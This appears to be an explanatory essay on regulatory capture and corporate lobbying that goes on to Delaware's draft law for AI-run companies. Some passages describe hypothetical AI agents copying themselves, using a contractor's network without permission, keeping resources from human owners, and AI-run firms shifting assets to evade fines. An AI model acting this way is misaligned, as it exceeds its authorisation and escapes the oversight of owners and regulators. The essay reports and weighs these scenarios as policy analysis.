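The largest dataset, from *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), contains 42.3 million comments to 44 agencies from 2016 to 2026. The researchers used language models to link comments to provisions and to agencies' responses. Agencies agreed with 25 percent of the comments they responded to, partly agreed with 11 percent and disagreed with 35 percent. They took wording directly from 26 percent of the comments linked to provisions they added and about 11 percent of those linked to provisions they modified. But the researchers only linked comments that resembled the provision in the final rule,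 so the share of all comments that supply wording is probably much lower.

Similar wording in a comment and a final rule also doesn't prove that the comment caused the change. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) compared individual obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties, in proposed and final EPA rules. The EPA revised 69 percent of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5 percent of the rest. Among obligations in the same rulemaking, however, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had addressed.

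This suggests that agencies change rules largely for other reasons, but Fan and Yao could analyse only about a third of the comments on the rules they sampled, partly because many were in attached files. Organisations often submit comments as attachments, so the comments they couldn't analyse may include much of what industry sent.

The changes agencies make in response to comments may be small. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, significantly more often than requests for a different policy. A clarification can still be valuable to a company if it settles whether a rule covers its product.

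### Private contact before the public can comment

Companies can also influence a rule before an agency publishes a proposal for comment. If the agency changes the proposal too much afterward, courts may require another round of comments, so officials try to settle the main questions early. They also need information that only the industry has. One EPA official said that if the agency worked alone from textbooks, its rules would be "ridiculous", because it didn't fully understand what it was regulating.

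Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, counted the EPA's early contacts with outside groups for 90 rules on toxic air pollution. Before proposing a rule, the agency recorded an average of 84 informal contacts with industry, such as letters, calls and meetings, and another 86 written exchanges that followed formal requests for information. Public interest groups averaged 0.7 contacts per rule. The EPA didn't have to record these contacts, so the true numbers may be higher.

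Some companies offer agencies a finished text, as they do with legislators. One corporate official said he spent about nine months writing a regulation and its supporting explanation, some 300 pages in all, and gave them to the EPA before the agency had really begun its own work. He said the submission had "a tremendous impact".

Industry also dominated the public comment period. It sent 81 percent of the comments on the 90 rules, while public interest groups sent 4 percent and commented on fewer than half of the rules. Of the significant changes the EPA made after the comment period, 83 percent weakened the rule.

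The 83 percent figure is less reliable than the counts of contacts. Student coders sometimes disagreed about how to classify a change, and their method couldn't distinguish large changes from small ones. The figure also depends on the assumption that industry asked for the weakening changes, since the EPA usually didn't name the commenters. The EPA might also have proposed stricter rules than it wanted because it expected to compromise. But coding errors seem unlikely to explain the gap between 84 contacts and 0.7.

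Companies get another chance to influence important rules when the White House budget office reviews them. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) studied more than 1,500 of these reviewed rules and found that lobbying was associated with changes. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. An earlier study described in the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* found that rules discussed in meetings with outsiders were 29 percent more likely to change. Groups probably ask for meetings about the rules they think they can change, so some of these rules might have changed anyway.

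### What companies tell the government about AI

Individuals can greatly outnumber companies in federal consultations on AI. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined a 2024 consultation on AI models that anyone can download. Of the 326 comments, 74 percent came from individuals, 9 percent from firms and 3 percent from trade associations. Aaronson and Moreno saw little sign that officials had responded to the comments.

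Tran and colleagues looked at the evidence in longer comments. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 dockets, each of which is the file for a proposed rule or a request for information. All dealt with AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. After removing comments shorter than two pages, duplicates from mass campaigns and some unusable files, they had 2,664 left. Among those, companies were now the largest group of commenters.

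The researchers used a language model to extract each sentence that cited a source, and the source itself, from links, footnotes and reference lists. They tested it on about a hundred comments they had marked up by hand. It found between 81 and 90 percent of the citations, depending on the type, and roughly 80 percent of what it extracted was correct. They then classified the sources as research articles, legal sources, government resources or websites, and compared commenters, controlling for comment length.

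| Commenter | Citations in a comment of typical length, compared with a company's |
|---|---|
| Individual | 0.6 times |
| Company | 1 (about four citations) |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times |
| Civil society group | 2.3 times |
| University | 2.4 times |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies did. If companies were trying to overwhelm regulators with technical sources, their comments would probably contain more of them than other commenters' did. The result is also awkward for AI companies that call for evidence-based policy.

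But information capture depends on the total amount of material, and the comparison holds length constant. The study's model implies that doubling a comment's length multiplies its citations by about 2.4. A company could therefore match a university's citations by writing twice as much, which would also give the agency twice as much to read.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of technical material. A battery maker could submit 3,000 pages of its own test results and cite nothing. Trade associations often speak for companies, which also complicates the comparison. They cited legal sources about three times as often as companies did, which may mean companies leave legal arguments to their associations.

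Officials may find it hard to judge the research that companies cited. When companies cited their own research articles, 64 percent of the articles were preprints, which had not been peer reviewed, compared with 39 percent for universities. Preprints are normal in AI research, though, and companies were not unusually likely to cite their own work. Of all citations to a commenter's own work, 55 percent came from 38 organisations, only ten of which were companies.

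The study can't show what companies said in private meetings, or whether any comment changed a decision. Many of the dockets had not produced a regulation, so there was often no final rule to compare with the comments. The findings are good evidence against the claim that companies dominate AI policy by citing more sources in public comments, but they reveal little about influence through other channels. In the air pollution rules, industry's advantage was largest before the comment period began.

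### Standards and the code of practice in Europe

The European Union's AI Act gives private bodies a larger formal role. The law sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and relies on two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for the technical details. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but once the EU has officially listed one, any system that meets it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. Most companies will probably find following the standards easier than proving compliance some other way.

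National standards bodies send experts to JTC 21, the joint committee that does this work. Employers usually pay for the experts' time, so large companies can take part more easily than charities. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies. Engineers who build AI systems are likely to know which tests are practical, but their employers benefit if the tests are easy to pass.

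The EU used a more open process for its code of practice for general-purpose models, which it published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote the text, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations could comment on drafts. But model developers also had separate workshops with the experts, and campaigners, including Corporate Europe Observatory, complained that this gave the companies privileged access. The drafters had a practical reason to consult the companies closely, because the code is voluntary and would achieve little if they refused to sign it. Meta refused anyway, arguing that the code went beyond the AI Act, so access to the drafters evidently didn't get the company everything it wanted.

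## How much of lobbying depends on people rather than text?

The corporate official who wrote a 300-page regulation for the EPA also needed someone at the agency to read it. A consumer group might have written an equally good draft and had nobody to give it to. Lobbyists tend to say that clients pay for their knowledge of policy and of how government works, while critics say clients pay for access to their friends. The answer matters for AI-run firms, which could produce text cheaply but might still need people to get access. Knowledge and friends are hard to separate because anyone who has spent years in Congress has both. Researchers have therefore looked for situations in which one changes and the other doesn't.

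### When a senator leaves office

Suppose an aide works on product safety for a senator for ten years and then becomes a lobbyist for battery makers. When the senator retires, the lobbyist still knows as much about product safety, but her old boss no longer has a vote. If her clients were paying only for her knowledge, her income shouldn't change.

In *Revolving door lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) found that lobbyists' revenue depends partly on their personal connections to serving politicians. The revenue of lobbyists who had worked for a senator fell by 24 percent when that senator left office, and fell further if the senator was senior. Their article *The Power of K Street*, based on an earlier version of the study, put the loss at $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist's practice and found that it lasted at least three years.

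Former staffers' lobbying revenue dropped suddenly when their senator left office. That doesn't look like the gradual decline we might see if fading politicians attracted weaker staff, whose business would have shrunk anyway. Revenue also dropped in a small group of cases where the senator left unexpectedly, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010).

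The 24 percent is only part of the value of a lobbyist's connections, because she may know many other people in Congress. *Cashing In On Connections* (McCrain) found that former aides' earnings also depend on their ties to other staff, who may stay after the senator has gone. But some of the remaining revenue must pay for knowledge. *From the Halls of Congress to K Street* (Ban, Palmer and Schneer, 2019) found that former staff earned more than their peers when politics was uncertain, perhaps because clients then want someone who understands the process.

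### When a legislator changes committees

*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014) uses records of about 37,000 federal lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi counted a lobbyist as connected to a legislator if the lobbyist personally donated to the legislator's campaign. The median donation was only $500, so they treated it as a sign of an existing relationship rather than a payment for access. The measure misses many relationships, since only 39 percent of a group of lobbyists with relatives in Congress had donated to those relatives.

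Suppose a health care lobbyist's friend in the House moves from a health committee to a defence committee. If the lobbyist mainly sells knowledge of health care, he should keep lobbying on it and get to know the health committee's new members. If he mainly sells access to his friend, he should start lobbying on defence.

When legislators changed committees, the lobbyists connected to them tended to follow, taking up 17 to 77 percent more of the legislators' new subjects than other lobbyists did, depending on what the comparison held constant. These percentages are large partly because a lobbyist and a legislator had, on average, only 0.16 new subjects in common. Lobbyists followed only legislators of their own party.

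Expertise still mattered to some extent. About 17 percent of the non-specialist lobbyists connected to a legislator came from the opposing party, and the share was about nine percentage points higher among specialists. Legislators who wanted information would have a reason to make this exception for experts, because experts with opposite biases can expose each other's exaggerations. There is no obvious reason to make it if they only wanted favours.

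Clients paid more for connections than for expertise. Lobbying firms file reports that state what a client paid, and the average was $63,200. The amount was 8 to 10 percent higher if the team included someone connected to a legislator who worked on the subject, and 3 to 5 percent higher if it included a specialist. When Bertrand and colleagues estimated the value of individual lobbyists, they found no premium for specialists. When spending on a subject rose, most of the lobbyists who moved into it were non-specialists, which suggests that expertise is fairly easy to acquire or borrow.

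Personal connections may also help legislators. John Boehner, who later became Speaker of the House, said in 2006 that without long-standing personal relationships, members could not tell honest lobbyists from dishonest ones. If he was right, a free draft, the legislative subsidy that Hall and Deardorff describe, saves an office little time if staff don't know who wrote it and so have to check every line.

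### Do connections still pay?

A record 866 people moved from Congress to lobbying in 2025, 60 percent more than in 2024, according to LegiStorm (2026), a firm that tracks congressional staff. Such moves usually slow in a presidential election year and pick up the year after, so some increase was likely. But the total also passed the previous record of 777, set in 2007.

Some people who bring connections to a lobbying firm don't have to register as lobbyists. In *Shadow Lobbyists* (2023), d'Este and co-authors found that firms' lobbying revenue rose by 10 to 20 percent when former officials joined without registering. Studies that use only the public register will miss this effect.

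Connections also lose value over time. *Working for the Revolving Door* (Bils and Judd, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which a lobbyist's connections are useful only while former colleagues remain in government. Most people in the model leave government fairly early. A few stay long enough to know a great many people and become "superstars" as lobbyists, but their advantage fades quickly as their contacts leave too. The model doesn't measure what connections are worth today, but it implies that a company would have to keep hiring people who have recently left government to maintain its connections.

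High fees don't prove that connections change policy, since clients may be overpaying. Dwidar and Thomas (2024), in *The Limits of the Revolving Door*, tested whether connections influence federal agencies. They measured how much wording final rules shared with about 2,000 comments that interest groups had submitted between 2000 and 2016. They expected more shared wording when groups employed former officials as lobbyists, but found no evidence of this.

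This is a real problem for the view that the revolving door controls regulation. But personal connections should matter least in written comments, because the agency has to consider comments from strangers too. A former official may be more useful before the agency proposes a rule, when the EPA had many of its private contacts with industry. Dwidar and Thomas also cite earlier work by Baumgartner and colleagues, in which hiring former officials was one of the most consistent signs of lobbying success.

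### Who gets to meet a member of Congress?

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment from the summer of 2013. CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, emailed 191 House offices asking each to meet about a dozen CREDO members who lived nearby to discuss a bill to ban a chemical. All of these members had given money to political campaigns. The group described them as "active political donors" to a randomly chosen third of the offices and as "concerned constituents" to the rest. The emails were otherwise the same.

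| Most senior person who met the group | Described as constituents (127 offices) | Described as donors (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official, including those above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 56.7% | 51.6% |

The donors were no more likely to get a meeting, but they were much more likely to get one with someone important. The percentages in the top row represent only three and eight offices, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, differences as large as those in the first two rows would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

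The emails didn't name the donors or say they had given to that particular legislator, so the offices weren't knowingly doing a favour for a friend. The offices may have hoped for future donations, or taken the word "donors" as a sign that the group was serious. Kalla and Broockman think large donors probably get even better treatment, because they often give legislators cheques in person and form relationships with them.

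The experiment measured access but can't show whether access changed policy. Only nine legislators signed on to the bill during the study, and the share was the same in both groups. Some of the nine had never answered the request for a meeting.

### Regulators who think like the industry

Officials may also come to share an industry's view of the world even when they don't want a donation or a job. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, calls this cultural capture and argues that regulators are more likely to adopt a position if it comes from people they identify with, people of higher status or people in their own social circle.

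Laboratory evidence makes this plausible. Kwak describes an experiment in which trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than those of other platoons, although the army had assigned them to platoons at random. In another experiment, people made more generous offers to players labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were also effectively random.

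He also tells a story from 2010, when staff setting up the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial institution. One of its executives introduced himself to someone he took for a member of the visiting team. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, explaining that they worked for the institution's existing regulator.

It is hard to show that such feelings changed a decision. In the 1990s a Californian sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the bank's federal regulator proposed a rule that classified late fees as interest, so only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its card business, would apply. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won. An official who identified with bankers might well have written that rule, but so might one who had concluded, on the merits, that sparing banks from fifty sets of state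 rules would make credit cheaper, and the public record would look the same.

Kwak (2016) concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that cultural capture is hard to prove, because regulatory decisions have many causes and nobody collects figures on how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children. He still thinks it would be a mistake to ignore cultural capture, because rules against bribery do nothing to stop it. That's fair, but the idea could explain almost any decision in an industry's favour, so it is easy to abuse. Kwak accepts that cultural capture won't always meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture.

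### Employers and their voters

A company can influence a legislator by employing people in the district. If a battery factory has 2,000 workers and the local legislator won the last election by 1,500 votes, the legislator will worry about anything that might close the factory, whether or not the company hires a lobbyist. Amazon's promise of jobs in Virginia may have worked in a similar way.

Companies can also ask their workers to take part in politics. Hertel-Fernandez, who studied ALEC's model bills, examined this practice in *Politics at Work*. In a survey he commissioned of 1,032 workers, about a quarter had heard about politics from their bosses. He estimated in *The American Prospect* that this represented between 29 and 39 million Americans. By comparison, political parties contacted about 100 million people during the 2012 election.

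BenefitsPRO (2018) reported that business leaders in another of his surveys rated mobilising employees about as effective at changing policy as hiring lobbyists, and more effective than donating through a political action committee. These leaders run such programmes or might want to, so their opinions are weak evidence that mobilising workers succeeds. Employers can at least reach people whom a party might not. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Power and politics in the U.S. workplace*, over 60 percent of workers have coworkers who don't share their political affiliation.

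Much of employers' political recruitment of workers is harmless. Hertel-Fernandez's *When Bosses Recruit Employees into Politics* (Scholars Strategy Network) reports that some firms only help workers register and vote, and that most workers contacted by their employers didn't feel intimidated. But it also estimates that between 4 and 14 million Americans had received coercive messages. His article *How Employers Recruit Their Workers into Politics* (2016) explains that since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling on political spending, many private employers have been legally allowed to fire or discipline workers who refuse to take part.

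### Which channels depend most on particular people?

The evidence suggests this rough order, from the channel that depends most on who is involved to the one that depends least:

1. Personal ties and careers. A lobbyist who loses her senator loses revenue even though she knows as much as before, and a better-informed stranger is a poor substitute.
2. Framing. If Kwak is right, an argument persuades regulators partly because of who makes it, but most of his evidence comes from laboratories, and ideas also spread in print.
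3. Money. House offices gave better access to donors whose names they didn't know, so other donors would probably have done as well.
4. Jobs. An employer needs many workers who can vote, but it doesn't much matter which ones.
5. Drafting and information. Someone has to get the text to an official who will read it, but clients pay little extra for specialists, and a company can replace the person who wrote the draft.
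6. Volume of participation. Agencies have to consider comments from anyone, and groups with former officials on their payroll had no measurable advantage in getting their wording into rules.

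## What is an AI-run firm, and would the law allow one?

In an AI-run firm, AI systems make most of the business decisions. Google and OpenAI sell AI, but people run them. A company can also use AI heavily without being AI-run. For example, a battery maker's software might forecast demand, answer customers and draft contracts while its managers choose the suppliers and set the prices. The company would become AI-run if the software also made those choices and decided whether to oppose a ten-day deadline for reporting fires, while the owners mostly read the results.

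No sharp line separates a firm that uses AI heavily from one that AI controls. A manager who approves every AI recommendation within ten seconds is formally in charge but isn't deciding much.

### How close companies have come

The clearest example of an AI-run firm in late 2026 is Andon Market, a small San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. It is run by an AI agent, which is software that carries out tasks on its own instead of only answering questions. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes how the agent, called Luna, decides on stock and prices, hires employees and posts monthly updates to the shop's blog. The shop is evidence that people can put an agent in charge of a business, but not that the business makes money.

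Large companies seem to use AI heavily without yet letting it run them. Patrick Callahan, who chairs a Delaware committee on the subject, said in June that the investment bank Morgan Stanley already gives AI agents access to stock trading platforms, the local newsroom Spotlight Delaware reported. Trading shares is only a small part of running a bank. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in late 2025 that he wanted his company to become the first big firm run by an AI, which implies he didn't think one existed yet.

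### What existing law allows

No AI system has legal personhood (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026), so an AI can't own a company or make a contract for itself. But a company is a legal person, and an AI could run one. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) says Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human. A human board could still approve whatever an AI proposed.

Limited liability companies (LLCs) have looser rules and don't need a board. In 2023 John Nay, who heads the legal AI company Norm Ai, argued in *Science* that several states' laws don't clearly rule out a company that an AI agent runs by itself. GovTech reported that Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thought an agent probably couldn't start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. Both could be right, since a person could start the company and then leave an agent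 to run it.

An AI-run firm would be an ordinary company that software manages, as Markovic (2026) notes in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*. At least four states prohibit AI personhood, but because an AI-run firm would be an ordinary company, it can probably exist already, as long as nobody needs the law to recognise the AI as its manager. Some governments are considering that recognition. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a category of non-human corporation in June 2026, and Delaware has a detailed draft.

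### What Delaware's draft would let an AI decide

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated June 2, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. An AIC would have a single owner, called the member, and its manager would be an AI agent that works toward set goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". Other states are likely to notice, because nearly 2.3 million businesses, including more than two thirds of the Fortune 500, have their legal home in Delaware.

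| Decision | Who would make it |
|---|---|
| Running the business and making contracts | AI agent |
| Paying profits to the owner | AI agent or owner |
| Choosing, changing or retraining the agent | Owner |
| Changing the company's stated purpose | Owner |
| Suing someone in the company's name | Owner |
| Closing the company | Owner, a court or the state official in charge of the trial |

The principal drafter told Spotlight Delaware that the agent could file and defend lawsuits, but under the June text only the owner may file one in the company's name, as the row on lawsuits shows.

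An AIC could have any lawful purpose except banking. The draft contains no rule on lobbying, so an AIC could apparently take part in politics like any other company.

The owner would owe the AIC duties of loyalty and care, and would have to run it whenever it had no agent. But the owner needn't be human, and in Delaware's trial it would always be another company, because only business entities could apply to take part. That company would have to name a human representative, who might know very little about what the agent was doing.

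### Who would pay for the harm

Suppose a Delaware battery company sets up an AIC to buy battery packs and resell them to shops. The secretary of state has set the minimum capital at $250,000, and the AIC has $400,000 when a bad batch causes $5 million in damage. As with an LLC, the AIC would owe the $5 million and its owner normally wouldn't. The owner would be liable if it had used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or if it should have known that the AIC was doing business outside its stated purpose.

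The drafter compared this to the protection that any LLC gives its owners. But a human manager who defrauds someone can be personally liable, and an AIC has no human manager. According to TechSpot, Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the shield looked too generous and lacked a developed justification.

Another clause could greatly weaken the shield. The owner would have to keep adding money so that the AIC's assets exceeded its liabilities plus the minimum capital, and creditors could enforce that duty. Read literally, this would require the battery company to add about $4.85 million after the accident, enough to cover all the damage. The drafters can hardly have meant to cancel the shield, so a court would have to reconcile the two clauses.

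Before dealing with a customer, an AIC would have to disclose its owner's name, the owner's protection from liability, the date the test would end and where to complain. It would also have to disclose that Delaware doesn't endorse the product. Its customers could only be businesses, because the draft limits tests to "counterparties", which it defines to exclude individuals. This would reduce the risk to the public, but someone who bought batteries from a shop might never learn that an AIC had supplied them.

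### A trial the public could barely see

AICs would exist only in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which a government suspends some of its rules. Delaware's sandbox would last 30 months, and each company's test could last up to 24 months. Applicants could ask for exemptions from state laws and licensing requirements, but not from criminal or consumer protection law. The agency that administers a rule could refuse to waive it. Applicants would also have to swear that they could shut down the AI agent.

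A committee with ten voting members, including the attorney general and the chief justice, would decide who could take part, and nobody could appeal its decisions. Records that companies gave the committee would be exempt from the state's public-records law, but the committee would have to publish a final report.

Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee, appoint two of its other members and set the minimum capital. She has promoted the idea, saying that a new type of company would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Company taxes and fees already bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. An AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000, so even 10,000 of them would add only $10 million. State officials probably care more about Delaware remaining the place where companies register than about revenue from this tax.

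By November 19, nobody had introduced the bill, according to Quinn. State Representative Cyndie Romer told Spotlight Delaware that legislators would not consider it until 2027. It would need votes from three fifths of the members of each chamber because it imposes a tax. Markovic reports that the draft has cleared a "legislative subcommittee", which belongs to the state's AI Commission, an advisory body, rather than to the legislature.

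### Who wrote the draft?

Patibanda-Sanchez announced the plan in Fortune on July 14, 2026, in an article she wrote with Nay. The bill's principal drafter appears to have come from outside Nay's company, Norm Ai. Spotlight Delaware identifies him as John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer at the Wilmington firm Richards Layton and Finger, but didn't report whether he was working for a client.

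The state had started the project a year earlier. In July 2025 the Delaware Department of State's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025) announced a joint resolution in favour of a sandbox and invited interested companies to get in touch. By the end of that year Patibanda-Sanchez had formed a group to work out a structure, which the AI Commission's subcommittee would turn into draft legislation, according to the *Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission Annual Report 2025* (2025). The work was well under way by April 2026, when the investor Mark Cuban called for a state to let people form companies with AI agents and Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!"

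Norm Ai's role is less clear. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC*, write that the company leads a public-private partnership developing "the framework for industry engagement", which could mean recruiting companies for the trial rather than drafting the law. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* describes the partnership as developing the whole initiative. Neither article explains how Norm Ai would benefit. Norm Ai sells legal AI, so it might well find customers among businesses that need their agents to obey a new law, but this is an inference from its line of work.

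Some businesses would clearly gain from the text. Every AIC would need a registered agent, a firm that accepts legal papers for it, and only firms that already serve more than 50 other entities could act as one. This requirement might keep out unreliable operators, but it would also protect established firms from newcomers, the kind of favour Stigler expected industries to seek.

None of this meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. A private lawyer led the drafting and a private company has a stake in the project, but nobody has shown that an industry turned the text away from the public interest. Delaware also has its own reasons to want the law, much as voters and legislators had their own reasons to want offshore drilling.

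### Congress asks questions

James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer on October 26, 2026, to ask for documents about the plan. TechSpot reports that he wanted details of safety assessments and of industry's involvement. He was concerned that putting an AI in charge could protect owners and investors from liability for harm. In a news release carried by Targeted News Service, he also complained of a "lack of transparency". He warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do on AI.

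By late October, only Meyer's office had replied publicly, saying it was reviewing the letter. If Delaware hands over the documents, they may establish what Norm Ai did.

### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose a different kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people would own and AIs would run. It is meant to solve the problem of telling which AI did what, which the Delaware draft mostly does not address.

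In their example, a householder lets an AI agent speed up a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies, and together they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one is to blame.

In such a case, the law would have to connect the agents' actions to a person. It would also have to pick out a stable group of agents with common goals, so that a penalty falls on the agents responsible. Arbel and colleagues call the first thin identity and the second thick identity. They think thick identity will matter more as agents do things that no human ordered or could easily have prevented.

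Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and only actions taken with it would legally count as the A-corp's. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents. Anyone harmed could then trace a certified action to the owner, which would solve the problem of thin identity.

The argument for thick identity is more speculative. Agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and they would hold these through A-corps. A manager that gave broad permissions to an agent with different goals could lose those resources, so managers would have reason to grant permissions carefully. Careless A-corps would run out of money, and the survivors would each behave like a single actor with consistent goals. A fine would deter them because it would leave them less to spend on those goals.

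This might work, but only if agents respond sensibly to fines and the law makes them use A-corps. Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough.

They also respond to the objection that A-corps would lead to "AI oligarchy and gradual disempowerment". If AIs manage companies better than people do, a growing share of the economy's money and computing power could end up in companies where people make no decisions. The owners might be rich on paper but unable to judge their managers' work or safely replace them. This objection applies especially to the proposal because it relies on AIs guarding resources for their own goals. Fines would work better on AIs that do this more reliably, but those AIs would also have more reason to keep the resources from their human owners.

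A supporter could reply that agents will do business anyway and that unregistered ones would be harder to control. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez defend the AIC similarly, warning that the activity would otherwise move offshore.

### Firms that copy themselves

Fines deter a company only if it can't escape them. Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argue that AI-run firms, which they call machine corporations or M-corps, could often escape them. Markovic describes their scenario, in which thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one M-corp, the group files court challenges, moves that firm's assets to sister companies and creates new companies to hold them.

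Suppose breaking a rule would earn a firm $3 million, with a 20 percent chance of a $15 million fine. The expected fine is also $3 million, so the firm has nothing to gain on average. If it can move all but $500,000 to a sister company before the regulator collects, the expected loss falls to $100,000, leaving an expected profit of $2.9 million. Human executives might still hesitate because they could go to prison, a risk that software running a firm would not face.

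People already hide assets in shell companies, and they can pay someone else to be the director on paper. Software would mainly make this cheaper and faster, since the new company's manager would be a copy of the old one. But the copy wouldn't automatically have the old company's bank accounts, licences or customers. Hoel and Aguirre are describing a hypothetical scenario.

They want every company to have at least one identifiable human with real control over it, but they admit they don't know how to stop people from taking money to pose as that person. They also expect prosecutors to struggle to prove what an M-corp intended, because the evidence could be spread over millions of documents. Delaware's draft addresses that problem by presuming that an agent intended its actions and their reasonably foreseeable consequences.

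The draft would also make copying difficult. An AIC couldn't own another AIC, each new test would need the committee's approval and fresh capital, and an AIC couldn't pay out money to its owner if that left it short of capital. But these rules would bind only companies that chose to register as AICs, and a firm that planned to dodge fines could remain an ordinary LLC or register abroad.

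## Which channels of capture would AI-run firms strengthen?

Nobody has studied lobbying by AI-run firms, since the clearest example of one so far is a small shop in San Francisco. Any answer is therefore an inference from how human-run firms influence law and what AI systems can do in late 2026. Human-run firms can buy the same AI tools, so some of the likely changes would happen even if people kept running every company. AI management would also remove the people who now decide which clauses to pursue and who sometimes object.

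The channels that depend least on particular people, drafting and volume of participation, would probably grow the most.

### Changes too small to notice

A company pursues few changes to the law today because each one takes skilled work. Someone has to read a bill, estimate what it would cost the company and think of wording that would help. In *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, Schneier and Sanders (2023) expected AI to make this work cheap. They were concerned about microlegislation, the political scientist Amy McKay's term for small pieces of proposed law that serve a narrow interest, sometimes unexpectedly. They give the example of a 2013 Massachusetts bill that would have restricted the commercial use of schoolchildren's data. Privacy advocates liked it, but Microsoft's lobbyists had asked for it to try to keep Google Docs out of classrooms.

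An AI system that produced microlegislation would have to propose small edits, predict whether a human reader would notice that they mattered, estimate what each edit was worth to the company, and work out whom to approach. In the battery bill, it might replace "within ninety days of a fire" with "within ninety days of confirming a fire". This would let the manufacturer delay the deadline by investigating slowly, though it looks like a clarification.

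McKay studied 564 amendments to the Affordable Care Act that a Senate committee considered in 2009, and the positions of 866 lobbying groups. She found that some lobbyists' comments turned directly into amendments, and that an amendment was more likely to pass if the groups behind it had given money to certain senators on the committee. Schneier and Sanders conclude that computer models can predict which amendments will succeed. They may be right, but patterns from one committee's work on one law might not hold elsewhere.

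*Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay 2023) describes an early test of AI as a lobbyist that is mainly of historical interest today. John Nay, whose company Norm Ai is now working with Delaware on AI-run companies, asked an OpenAI model whether bills in Congress were relevant to particular companies. The model was right 75.1 percent of the time, compared with 52.2 percent for a slightly older model and 70.9 percent for always answering "no". The newer model also wrote letters to the bills' sponsors. On behalf of a drug company, it praised a plan for the government to negotiate drug prices, which the company would probably have opposed. After Nay told the model to seek higher profits and give broader reasons for its requests, its next letter asked the government to consider research costs when negotiating.

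Current models are far better at this than Nay's, which was given only a bill's title, subjects and summary and a description of the company. An AI agent in 2026 can read the whole bill, the statutes it amends and the company's own accounts, and can check new bills in all fifty states every morning. Estimating what an edit is worth is still harder than writing it, because the value depends on how courts, customers and rivals respond.

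Cheap monitoring would help others too. The 2025 clause that limited the deduction for gambling losses was public for about two weeks before most people noticed it. A casino, a reporter or a senator's aide with a good monitoring tool could have found it on the first day.

### Cheap drafts and limited attention

Under the break-even rule, a firm lobbies for a tax provision if the expected gain exceeds the cost, so cheaper lobbying makes more provisions worth pursuing. If a clause would be worth $500,000 to a firm and a campaign would raise its chance of passing by one percentage point, the campaign is worth $5,000 on average. The firm won't pursue the clause if the campaign costs $50,000, but it will if AI reduces the cost to $500.

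There may be thousands of such clauses, but legislators don't have time to consider that many proposals. Suppose a committee's staff can seriously consider 100 outside proposals in a session and choose them at random. Suppose also that a proposal is worth $5,000 to the firm that sent it if the staff consider it, and nothing otherwise.

| Proposals sent | Chance that staff consider a given one | Average value of sending it | Average profit after a $500 cost |
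|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | $5,000 | $4,500 |
| 500 | 20% | $1,000 | $500 |
| 1,000 | 10% | $500 | $0 |
| 5,000 | 2% | $100 | −$400 |

Firms would stop at about 1,000 proposals because sending more would lose money. The staff would still consider only 100, so no more would become law than if firms had sent only 100. Together the firms would have spent $500,000 to gain $500,000.

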